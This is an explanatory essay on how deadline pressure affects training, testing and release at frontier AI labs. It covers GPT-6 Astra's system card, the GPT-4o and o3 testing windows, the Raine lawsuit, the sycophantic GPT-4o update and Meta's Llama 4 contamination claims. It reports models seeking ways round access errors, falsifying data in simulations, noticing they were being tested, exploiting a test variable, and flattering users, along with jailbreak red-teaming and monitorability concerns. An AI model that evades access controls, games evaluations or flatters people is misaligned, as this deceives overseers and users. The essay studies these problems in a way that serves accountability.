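# Deadline Pressure and Work Culture in Frontier AI Training: Shortcuts, Safety Testing and Staff Departures

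## How a frontier model is built, tested and released, and which steps a deadline can shorten

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each model requires large teams and a lot of computing power, and the companies often work to deadlines set by rivals, investors or their own public promises. Staff report working very long hours. Former employees and outside critics have argued that these schedules lead to shortcuts in training, benchmarking and safety testing, and some of them see the departure of well-known researchers as a sign of this.

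Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how a model is ordinarily built, tested and released. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers nearly every step. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 covers much the same topics, with chapters on training, evaluations, external testing and risk assessment.

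### From data to a trained model

Engineers first gather text, code and images, discard duplicates and junk, and filter out personal information. They should also check for benchmark contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training data, because a model trained on those questions will score higher than its abilities justify. Checking is slow, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone did it, so it is easy to skimp on.

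Contamination can also occur without any sign of haste. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. A team short of time could have skipped this step and published only the 100% score.

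The next step is pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Researchers prepare for it with ablations, small trial runs that change or remove one ingredient to see what difference it makes. With enough chips, a lab can run dozens of ablations at once. The main run is harder to speed up because each update to the model builds on the one before, so extra chips help only up to a point. A lab that is late will therefore try to save time by running fewer ablations beforehand or stopping the main run early. Either choice will probably produce a weaker model, which is primarily a commercial problem and only secondarily a safety problem.

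Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour and skills. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of Astra's safety work happened at this stage, including training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and stricter rules for users under 18. A shortcut here would mean skipping the last round of corrections and releasing the model with a fault that round might have removed.

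This part of the work has become fast. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, said the next version, GPT-6.1, was trained "largely within a week". OpenAI gives no such figure in its card, but the release dates are consistent with short cycles. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documented an update to both on 7 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Including the original Astra card, that makes five sets of safety documents in 75 days.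 As the later training stages shrink to weeks, testing takes up a larger share of the schedule, and a manager who needs to save a week becomes more likely to look for it in testing.

### Testing inside the company

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including dangerous things. OpenAI runs them under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on which risks to test for and which safeguards each risk level requires. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with High and Critical thresholds. Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, a first for OpenAI, and High for biology and chemistry. It stayed below High for self-improvement.

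Automated benchmarks can run in parallel on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. Checking whether a test measured the right thing takes longer. When OpenAI set Astra to attack a web browser with no human guidance, the model had a working exploit after 29 hours. Experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to exploit that version. In a protein-binding test, staff found by reading transcripts that some interim checkpoints had worked out how many right answers to expect because a variable in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI also published scores from a misconfigured health evaluation and corrected them on 22 September, nineteen days after launch. Haste can cause such errors, but so can ordinary carelessness, and the change log gives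 no cause.

Safety testing, which overlaps with these evaluations, checks for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour before a model is released or widely used inside the company. Testing before internal use has become more important because a company's own engineers are now among the first heavy users of a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before internal use. The company also restricted Astra's deployment for an initial period and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

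Some safety tests can only start once the model is finished. OpenAI wrote two of its alignment evaluations after Astra had finished training, so that training could not have fitted the model to them. In one, the model meets a warning or an access error partway through a task. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, against 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests give better evidence than those the developers have been optimising against for months, but they have to be run just before launch.

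Red-teaming is safety testing in which people deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, now with a lot of automated help. One measured part of the work on Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. On 10,000 chips that would take 20 hours, so spending more on chips can shorten the search. It shortens the next steps much less, because people have to study the successful attacks, devise a fix, adjust the model or its filters, and attack again. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added mitigations. To save time, a team can ship the fix without repeating the attacks, or test an earlier checkpoint and assume that the results hold for the later one.

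### Outside testers

Developers also give models to outside organisations for testing before release, usually late in the process, when the schedule has little spare time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and had high-volume access with visible reasoning for two of them. Apollo saw little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates gave no substantial evidence in either direction.

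The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar difficulty. It reported limited testing time and did not complete its agentic tests, which examine how well monitors can follow Astra's behaviour as it acts over many steps. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. External testing was least complete in the area where OpenAI had found a decline, which weakens the evidence behind this launch, whatever the reason for the gap.

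The next flagship had a longer testing window, which left time to find and fix a serious problem before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the nonprofit's work on biological risks, for which it received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the variant with filters off now refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went public on 17 November.

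SecureBio found the problem in four days. Repairing it and confirming the repair took two more weeks. If the launch had been fixed for 31 October, SecureBio would still have found the weakness, but OpenAI would have had one day to act on it. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout. The weakness mattered for cases where someone bypasses the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

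### The system card and the decision to release

OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of the launch. It did the same for GPT-6.2, whose card is dated 17 November, the day SecureBio gives for the model's public release. Staff can write much of a card while tests are still running, but they have to add the last results at the end. If a card appears weeks after the model, omits one version of it or never appears, users and outside researchers don't have the evidence when they need it. Publishing on time and correcting the card later is a less serious fault. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September, partly to add products and partly to clarify or correct the original.

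Management makes the release decision. For Astra, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Management can approve a model with known problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the later card, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse, adjusted what the models would refuse, and released them with the problem "partly mitigated", in Mowshowitz's words.

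A company can also release a model in stages and improve its safeguards as problems appear in use, which is known as iterative deployment. Axios reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". A staged release allows a company to keep a public date while holding back the riskiest access, although a gap of a few days leaves little time to learn from the first users.

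A shortcut is a step skipped, shortened or weakened to meet a date, judged against the developer's own stated process or common practice. Releasing a model with a weakness that the company has measured, weighed and disclosed may be a bad decision, but it is not a shortcut, because the company skipped no step. A short test is not necessarily a shortcut either. Apollo considered its three-day window limited, but the card mentions no promised minimum and no date that forced the limit. The one-week test of GPT-4o in 2024 became controversial because there was more evidence on both points.

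### Where the dates come from

Many deadlines come from rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases in response (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, *Fortune*). Companies also set deadlines for themselves. They need something to show at a developer conference, and they can't easily take back a public hint, such as OpenAI's statement earlier in launch week that Astra was coming soon. Investors expect products in return for their money, particularly around a funding round or a share offering. Computing time creates less visible deadlines, because a lab reserves a cluster of chips for a set period, idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, and another team is usually waiting to use them.

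On the same Monday that Altman welcomed DeepSeek's competition, Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI after four years. Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, argued that even if one lab truly wants to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously". The careful lab then has to choose between falling behind and going faster, and since every lab faces the same choice, all of them speed up. Adler called this "a really bad equilibrium", using the economists' term for a situation that no participant can improve by changing course alone. He hoped for regulation that would bind every lab at once.

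The argument assumes that skipping steps saves enough time to matter, that arriving second is a serious disadvantage, and that the labs cannot make credible promises to each other. Altman's response to DeepSeek is decent evidence for the second assumption. The first is less certain, because a lab can also go faster by buying chips, automating work or keeping its staff late, without cutting any tests. Adler's post described a pressure common to the whole industry and did not identify a test that OpenAI had skipped. It gives a reason to expect shortcuts, but other evidence is needed to establish whether a particular lab took one.

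### Telling causes apart

Critics of haste at AI companies often claim that deadlines cause shortcuts, that deadlines exhaust staff until they leave, and that shortcuts drive out staff who object to them. Any of these can be true without the others. A lab might meet its deadline by having everyone work weekends, and lose staff without skipping any tests. It might also drop a test that hardly anyone notices, and lose nobody. Records of dates and tests help show whether deadlines cause shortcuts. Evidence about exhaustion includes working hours, what departing staff say about them, and the measured effects of time pressure in other workplaces.

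Testimony about motive is needed to show that someone resigned over shortcuts. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a statement quoted by Nolan. This is close to direct support for the claim that he left over shortcuts. But Leike also described a long disagreement with the leadership over the company's core priorities, which could have led him to resign even without a launch date.

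All three claims face competing explanations. Weak management can lead to skipped tests and unhappy staff even on a relaxed schedule. Researchers with rare skills get better offers elsewhere, and they leave well-run labs too. Falling behind other labs is the most troublesome explanation because it can produce the whole pattern by itself. A lab whose models trail the competition can set harsh deadlines, lose ambitious people to the leaders and release a disappointing model, even if it ran every test in full.

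Four questions help to keep these apart in any particular case:

1. Was there a fixed date?
2. Did the company shorten a step?
3. Did harm or poor quality follow from it?
4. Did people leave because of it?

Astra's card contains little information about deadline pressure. OpenAI had announced that the launch was near, but the card gives no fixed date. Two outside testers had limited time, though it is unclear whether they had less than usual. The card does not attribute any harm to those limits, and it contains no information about why anyone left.

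The most reliable evidence on these questions comes from company documents: system cards, change logs, written policies and legal filings. They establish what happened and when, but the company chooses what to include, so an admission against its own interest (three days for Apollo, a misconfigured evaluation) deserves more trust than a statement that the new model is better aligned. Dated reports by outside testers such as SecureBio are about as reliable as company documents. Testimony from named people ranks next. They have reputations to lose and can be questioned, and they are often the only source on motive, but they may have seen only a small part of the company or left it angry.

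Anonymous sources in established news outlets rank lower. The reporter knows who they are and has usually checked their account with others, but readers can't judge what the sources saw or wanted. Anonymous posts on forums and social media rank last, because there may be nobody who can confirm that the poster ever worked at the company, and ten posts that agree may all come from one original.

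## OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o and o3, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and audio, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and the launch came less than a year after OpenAI had promised the White House to test new models rigorously for dangers such as helping people develop bioweapons. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, remains the main source on how OpenAI fitted the testing to the launch date.

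### The week before the launch

Three people who spoke to the Post anonymously, for fear of retaliation, said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

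The party is weak evidence, because companies book rooms in advance and the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. Many of them were dismayed because OpenAI seemed to treat its new protocol as an afterthought. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI would have done if a test had gone badly.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that he had realised in April that time for testing GPT-4o would be tight. He went to senior executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the final model. It lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds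 of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results.

These preparations make the week of testing look better than the party does. But the fallback also protected the launch date, since after a bad result OpenAI would have launched a different model in May rather than delay. The fallback also depended on reviewers recognising a bad result in time, which is harder when they are in a hurry.

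The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, and he did not think the team had "skirted" them. He also called the timing "squeezed" and the approach "just not the best way to do it", and said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had initially kept back some multimedia features for more safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future.

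One of the delayed features was voice, which OpenAI put off until the autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treated this delay as another sign of a rushed launch. It is at least as good a sign of caution, since OpenAI held the feature back even though many users had expected it on the first day.

Fortune (2024) later gave the testing period as nine days, also from unnamed sources, but the two extra days make little difference. Measured against OpenAI's own process, the compressed schedule was a fairly mild shortcut. None of these sources identified a skipped test, but OpenAI shortened the time for running the tests and reviewing the results to meet a date. The best evidence for this comes from the preparedness representative, who defended the work but still said the team should not repeat it. The Post did not report any dangerous capability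 that a longer test would have caught.

Outsiders had no way to check either side's account. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that the public had no meaningful assurance that companies follow their internal policies or back them with credible methods.

### The Raine lawsuit's allegation about the date

The Post did not explain why OpenAI's leaders chose that date in May. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that a later lawsuit accused Altman of moving up the GPT-4o deadline to compete with Google, and alleged that this made proper safety testing impossible. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed the suit against OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

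In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman learned in the spring that Google would unveil its new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he moved the launch to the day before. They also allege that safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming and that Altman personally overruled them.

The Raines make these claims "upon information and belief", which means that they believe them but don't know them first-hand. Their claim that testing took a single week relies on press reports, and their quotations from staff match the Post's, so the lawsuit is not independent evidence for it. The allegations about the original launch date and Altman's refusal are new. The Post mentioned complaints from employees, but it did not report that anyone had asked Altman for a delay. If documents or testimony confirmed the new allegations,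 the case for a deliberate shortcut would be much stronger.

Even if Altman did move the date, it would be hard to trace Adam's death to the lost testing time. The week of testing that the Post described covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm many people. Another month of those tests would have produced more evidence about bioweapons and cyberattacks, but probably none about how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager over several months.

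The Raine family has a better argument about the tests for self-harm. Citing OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, they argue that OpenAI had originally scored GPT-4o on single prompts, where the tester asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. GPT-4o scored 100% on such a test for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several exchanges, it scored 73.5%. The second test may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Running the single-prompt test for longer would not have revealed this. Staff would have had to write a different test, and nobody can know whether a later launch date would have led them to do so.

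Eleven months also passed between the launch and Adam's death. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times during that time, and the Raines allege that the company loosened its rules on discussing self-harm in February 2025. A court could find OpenAI at fault for those later decisions without finding anything wrong with the launch.

OpenAI denies liability. In a November 2025 court filing, described in the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI's public statement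 on the suit, argues that the family's excerpts from the chats need more context, but does not discuss the launch date or the time spent on testing.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. The litigation was still under way on 1 December, with 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that product liability law does not cover services. The claim that Altman moved the launch to beat Google remains an allegation.

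### Jan Leike's resignation

The Raines also allege that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of OpenAI's leading safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike followed within days. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. But Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI since that month, so the GPT-4o launch is unlikely to explain his resignation.

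Leike's stated reasons also predated the launch. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) quotes his sentence about safety and "shiny products" as beginning with "over the past years", words that some shorter quotations omit. He also complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research was becoming harder to do. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) gives this second complaint some support. It reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it had pledged for work on the most dangerous kinds of AI.

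In these statements Leike did not mention GPT-4o, its launch date or the week of testing. He may have counted GPT-4o among the "shiny products", but a shortage of chips for long-term research is a different complaint from a rushed test, and a separate team ran the preparedness evaluations. His resignation shows that a senior safety researcher thought OpenAI had had its priorities wrong for some time, but it is weak evidence about the GPT-4o launch.

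Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also left in 2024, wrote about companies that sow division among people who raise concerns, according to *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024). William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had repeatedly seen safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" so that a product could ship on time. The Raines use this remark in their account of the GPT-4o launch, but Saunders had resigned in February, three months before it. If he was right, OpenAI was rushing safety work before GPT-4o. By August 2024, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune.

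### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

OpenAI faced the same accusation in April 2025, eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, when the Financial Times reported that the company had given its safety staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarised the report. The models included o3, which OpenAI trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. Testers had had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and one person familiar with that work said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Someone familiar with o3's testing said safety testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important". The same person blamed the demand for faster releases and called the new approach "reckless".

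These sources were anonymous, but one outside evaluator made a similar complaint under its own name. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks on their own, tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before their release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as saying it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with "simple agent scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR also had less time to test o3 than it had for o1, OpenAI's previous flagship.

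METR's account therefore supports the claim that testing periods were getting shorter. It does not confirm the fall from six months to a few days, because it compares o3 with o1 and "relatively short" does not specify a length of time. METR's longer test of o1 was also limited, because it used an earlier checkpoint rather than the version OpenAI released.

| Model | Reported testing time | Source of the figure |
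|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Up to six months | Anonymous, in the Financial Times, via Windows Central |
| GPT-4o | One week | OpenAI's preparedness representative, in the Post |
| GPT-4o | Nine days | Anonymous, in Fortune |
| o3 | "Just days" | Anonymous, in the Financial Times, via Windows Central |
| o3, METR's tests | "Relatively short", less than for o1 | METR, via TechCrunch and TechTwisted |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. The week for GPT-4o covers only the final round of preparedness tests, not the dry runs, while the six months for GPT-4 is the longest any tester had. GPT-4 is also a high standard of comparison, because OpenAI had few established tests for dangerous capabilities at the time, so testers had to work out what to look for, and no rival was close behind.

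OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests, and that it had tested its models and reduced the catastrophic risks. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any tracked category of its Preparedness Framework.

### When fewer days mean less testing

OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point, because the amount of testing depends on people and machines as well as days. Ten testers working for six months put in about 1,250 working days between them. Doing the same work in one week would take 250 testers, which is impractical. Machines are easier to add. Automated tests that take one machine a month would take a hundred machines about seven hours. Staff can also write the tests in advance and try them on earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did with its dry runs for GPT-4o. With these methods, a company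 can do a lot of testing in a week between the final model and the launch.

As in red-teaming, extra computers help much less when each step depends on the one before. A tester notices something odd, forms an idea of the cause, writes a new test and studies the results. This may be why some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find. An automated test would have found them sooner only if someone had already suspected them and written a test for them. Repairs also take time. OpenAI and SecureBio spent two weeks on GPT-6.2's biological safeguards.

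Short tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, but a model that fails for three days with a simple scaffold might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more skilful prompting. METR had this worry about its own results for o3. It also applies to OpenAI's finding that o3 was below the High threshold, unless the company's staff had time to test the model more thoroughly than METR could. The Financial Times's sources suggest that they had little time. METR also warned that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

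OpenAI probably did less exploratory testing of o3 than of GPT-4, even if it ran more automated tests. A named evaluator and several anonymous sources said that testing time was short. None of them identified a dangerous ability in o3 that the tests had missed.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

Later in April 2025 OpenAI had a failure that longer testing might not have prevented. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake and describes in unusual detail how the company decides whether to release an update.

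During reinforcement learning in post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings could reward agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

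OpenAI then put the finished update through its usual checks. Automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness generally looked good. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. The users seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

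Some of the A/B test's evidence came from thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause the problem in training. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, so adding users or running the test for longer would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. The single-prompt tests for self-harm had a similar flaw, since a perfect score on isolated questions was little evidence of how the model would behave in long conversations.

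Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of those who tested the GPT-4o update reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Management had to choose between these impressions and good test scores, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

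The problem became obvious within two days of the full release. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to staff who try out a model by hand, and sometimes let volunteers use a new version before everyone else.

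A poor choice of measures explains this failure better than haste does. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. The company thought the update was minor and did not announce it in advance. It ran the checks that its process required at the time, so by that standard it took no shortcut.

Haste may still have contributed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and frequent releases leave less time to investigate a tester's vague complaint. A short delay to follow up the experts' unease might have been enough to reveal the problem, because it became clear quickly once everyone had the update. Staff had also known about sycophancy for long enough to write a test for it, and OpenAI does not explain whether they lacked the time or thought other tests more important. OpenAI is the only source for how the decision was made, and a rushed release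 would be more embarrassing to admit than an oversight.

### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red". He wanted them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and he delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Ten days is very little time to build and test a frontier model, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before the memo, and could have done much of the safety testing too. The memo is good evidence that a rival's success put OpenAI under pressure, but neither the memo nor the timing of the launch shows that the company shortened any tests. For GPT-4o, staff described the order of events and the preparedness representative confirmed the length of the testing. For o3, METR could compare its access with what it had been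 given before. A claim that OpenAI cut short the testing of GPT-5.2 would need similar evidence.

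## Meta's Llama 4 and the claim that test data was used to meet a deadline

In April 2025, an anonymous writer alleged that Meta's leaders had wanted to train Llama 4 on benchmark questions so that its scores would look respectable by a deadline. Llama 4 was the latest in a family of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta lets anyone download. Nobody has confirmed the accusation. Meta did acknowledge that spring that it had advertised Llama 4 with a score earned by a version the public could not use. The evidence for this is far stronger than the evidence for the anonymous accusation, though people often treat the two as one scandal.

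### The launch and the alleged deadline

Meta's Llama 3 led among models with downloadable weights in 2024. DeepSeek then overtook it with models that were also free to download. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) called this Meta's "real wake-up call" in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

On Saturday 5 April 2025 Meta released Scout and Maverick, the small and middle-sized members of the Llama 4 family, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. Technology companies seldom launch products at a weekend. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that "that's when it was ready", according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a review posted on LessWrong, cites a change in Meta's code which suggests that the company brought the launch forward from Monday 7 April.

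The anonymous post is the only direct source for a deadline at the end of April. The date is plausible because Meta had scheduled LlamaCon, a conference for developers who use Llama, for 29 April, and had originally meant to release Behemoth there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. But Meta had announced the conference publicly, so an outsider could have guessed the date. Meta also launched Scout and Maverick more than three weeks before the end of April, and a team desperate to improve its scores by the deadline would have had good reason to use those weeks.

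After the early launch, users found that the models performed much better on some services than on others. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president in charge of generative AI, replied in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. He wrote that he expected the public versions to need several days of adjustment because Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready". If he was right about the cause, Meta could have avoided this small and temporary harm by launching slightly later and giving hosting companies time to prepare.

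### The anonymous post and Meta's denial

The accusation appeared on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum for people in North America, and spread to Reddit and X. The poster claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation. In the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster wrote that the internal model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training. The poster alleged that the company's leadership then "suggested" mixing the test sets of various benchmarks into post-training to produce a result that "looks okay" on several measures. The poster added that the leaders might stop investing if the team missed the deadline at the end of April.

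The poster called the practice unacceptable. They claimed to have submitted their resignation and asked Meta to leave their name off Llama 4's technical report. They had also heard that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

According to the post, the leadership suggested mixing in test data. The poster did not say who did so, which benchmarks they used or how many questions they included. Nor did the poster state outright that the released models had been trained on that data, though the resignation implies that the poster thought so. The poster remains unidentified, and nobody has verified that this person worked at Meta. VentureBeat asked a Meta spokesperson about the post but had received no reply when it published its article. It reported that members of the online AI community doubted the post was authentic.

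Al-Dahle responded to the claim that Meta had trained on test sets by writing, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". Licheng Yu, a research manager at Meta, also denied under his own name that the team had overfitted to test sets, according to DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, an account translated from Chinese. Yu had led part of Llama 4's reinforcement learning, the stage where the cheating would have taken place. Both men had an interest in denying the claim, but unlike the poster, they also had reputations to lose.

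The LessWrong reviewer intensely disliked Llama 4 but still thought the accusation was probably false, partly because Meta would not have needed to cheat. Maverick was trained on about 22 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and a developer has to work hard to keep well-known test questions out of that much text. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets but did not say how thoroughly it had searched for stray questions, so his denial is compatible with some having been included by accident.

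### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions of that kind. If none of them were in its training data, it will get about 600 right. Now suppose 200 of the questions were in its training data with their answers, and it gets 95% of those right because it memorized them. It then answers 190 of those 200 questions and 480 of the other 800 correctly, for a total of 670. The developer reports a score of 67%, although the model's true accuracy is still 60%.

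The inflation equals the share of questions the model has seen, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on seen and unseen questions. Here, it is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only one point from the same leak. Contamination therefore helps weak models most, so a lab that has fallen behind has the most to gain from it.

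Repeating the test does not expose contamination, because anyone who asks the same 1,000 questions will get about 67% again. The LessWrong reviewer noted that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, confirmed Meta's scores on the benchmarks Meta had chosen. This is good evidence that Meta did not invent the numbers, but it is not evidence for or against contamination.

The most direct check is to search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test, or for canary strings, distinctive codes that benchmark designers put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. Outsiders could not do this for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, scored Meta zero on explaining how it processed its data and on naming an outside party with access to it.

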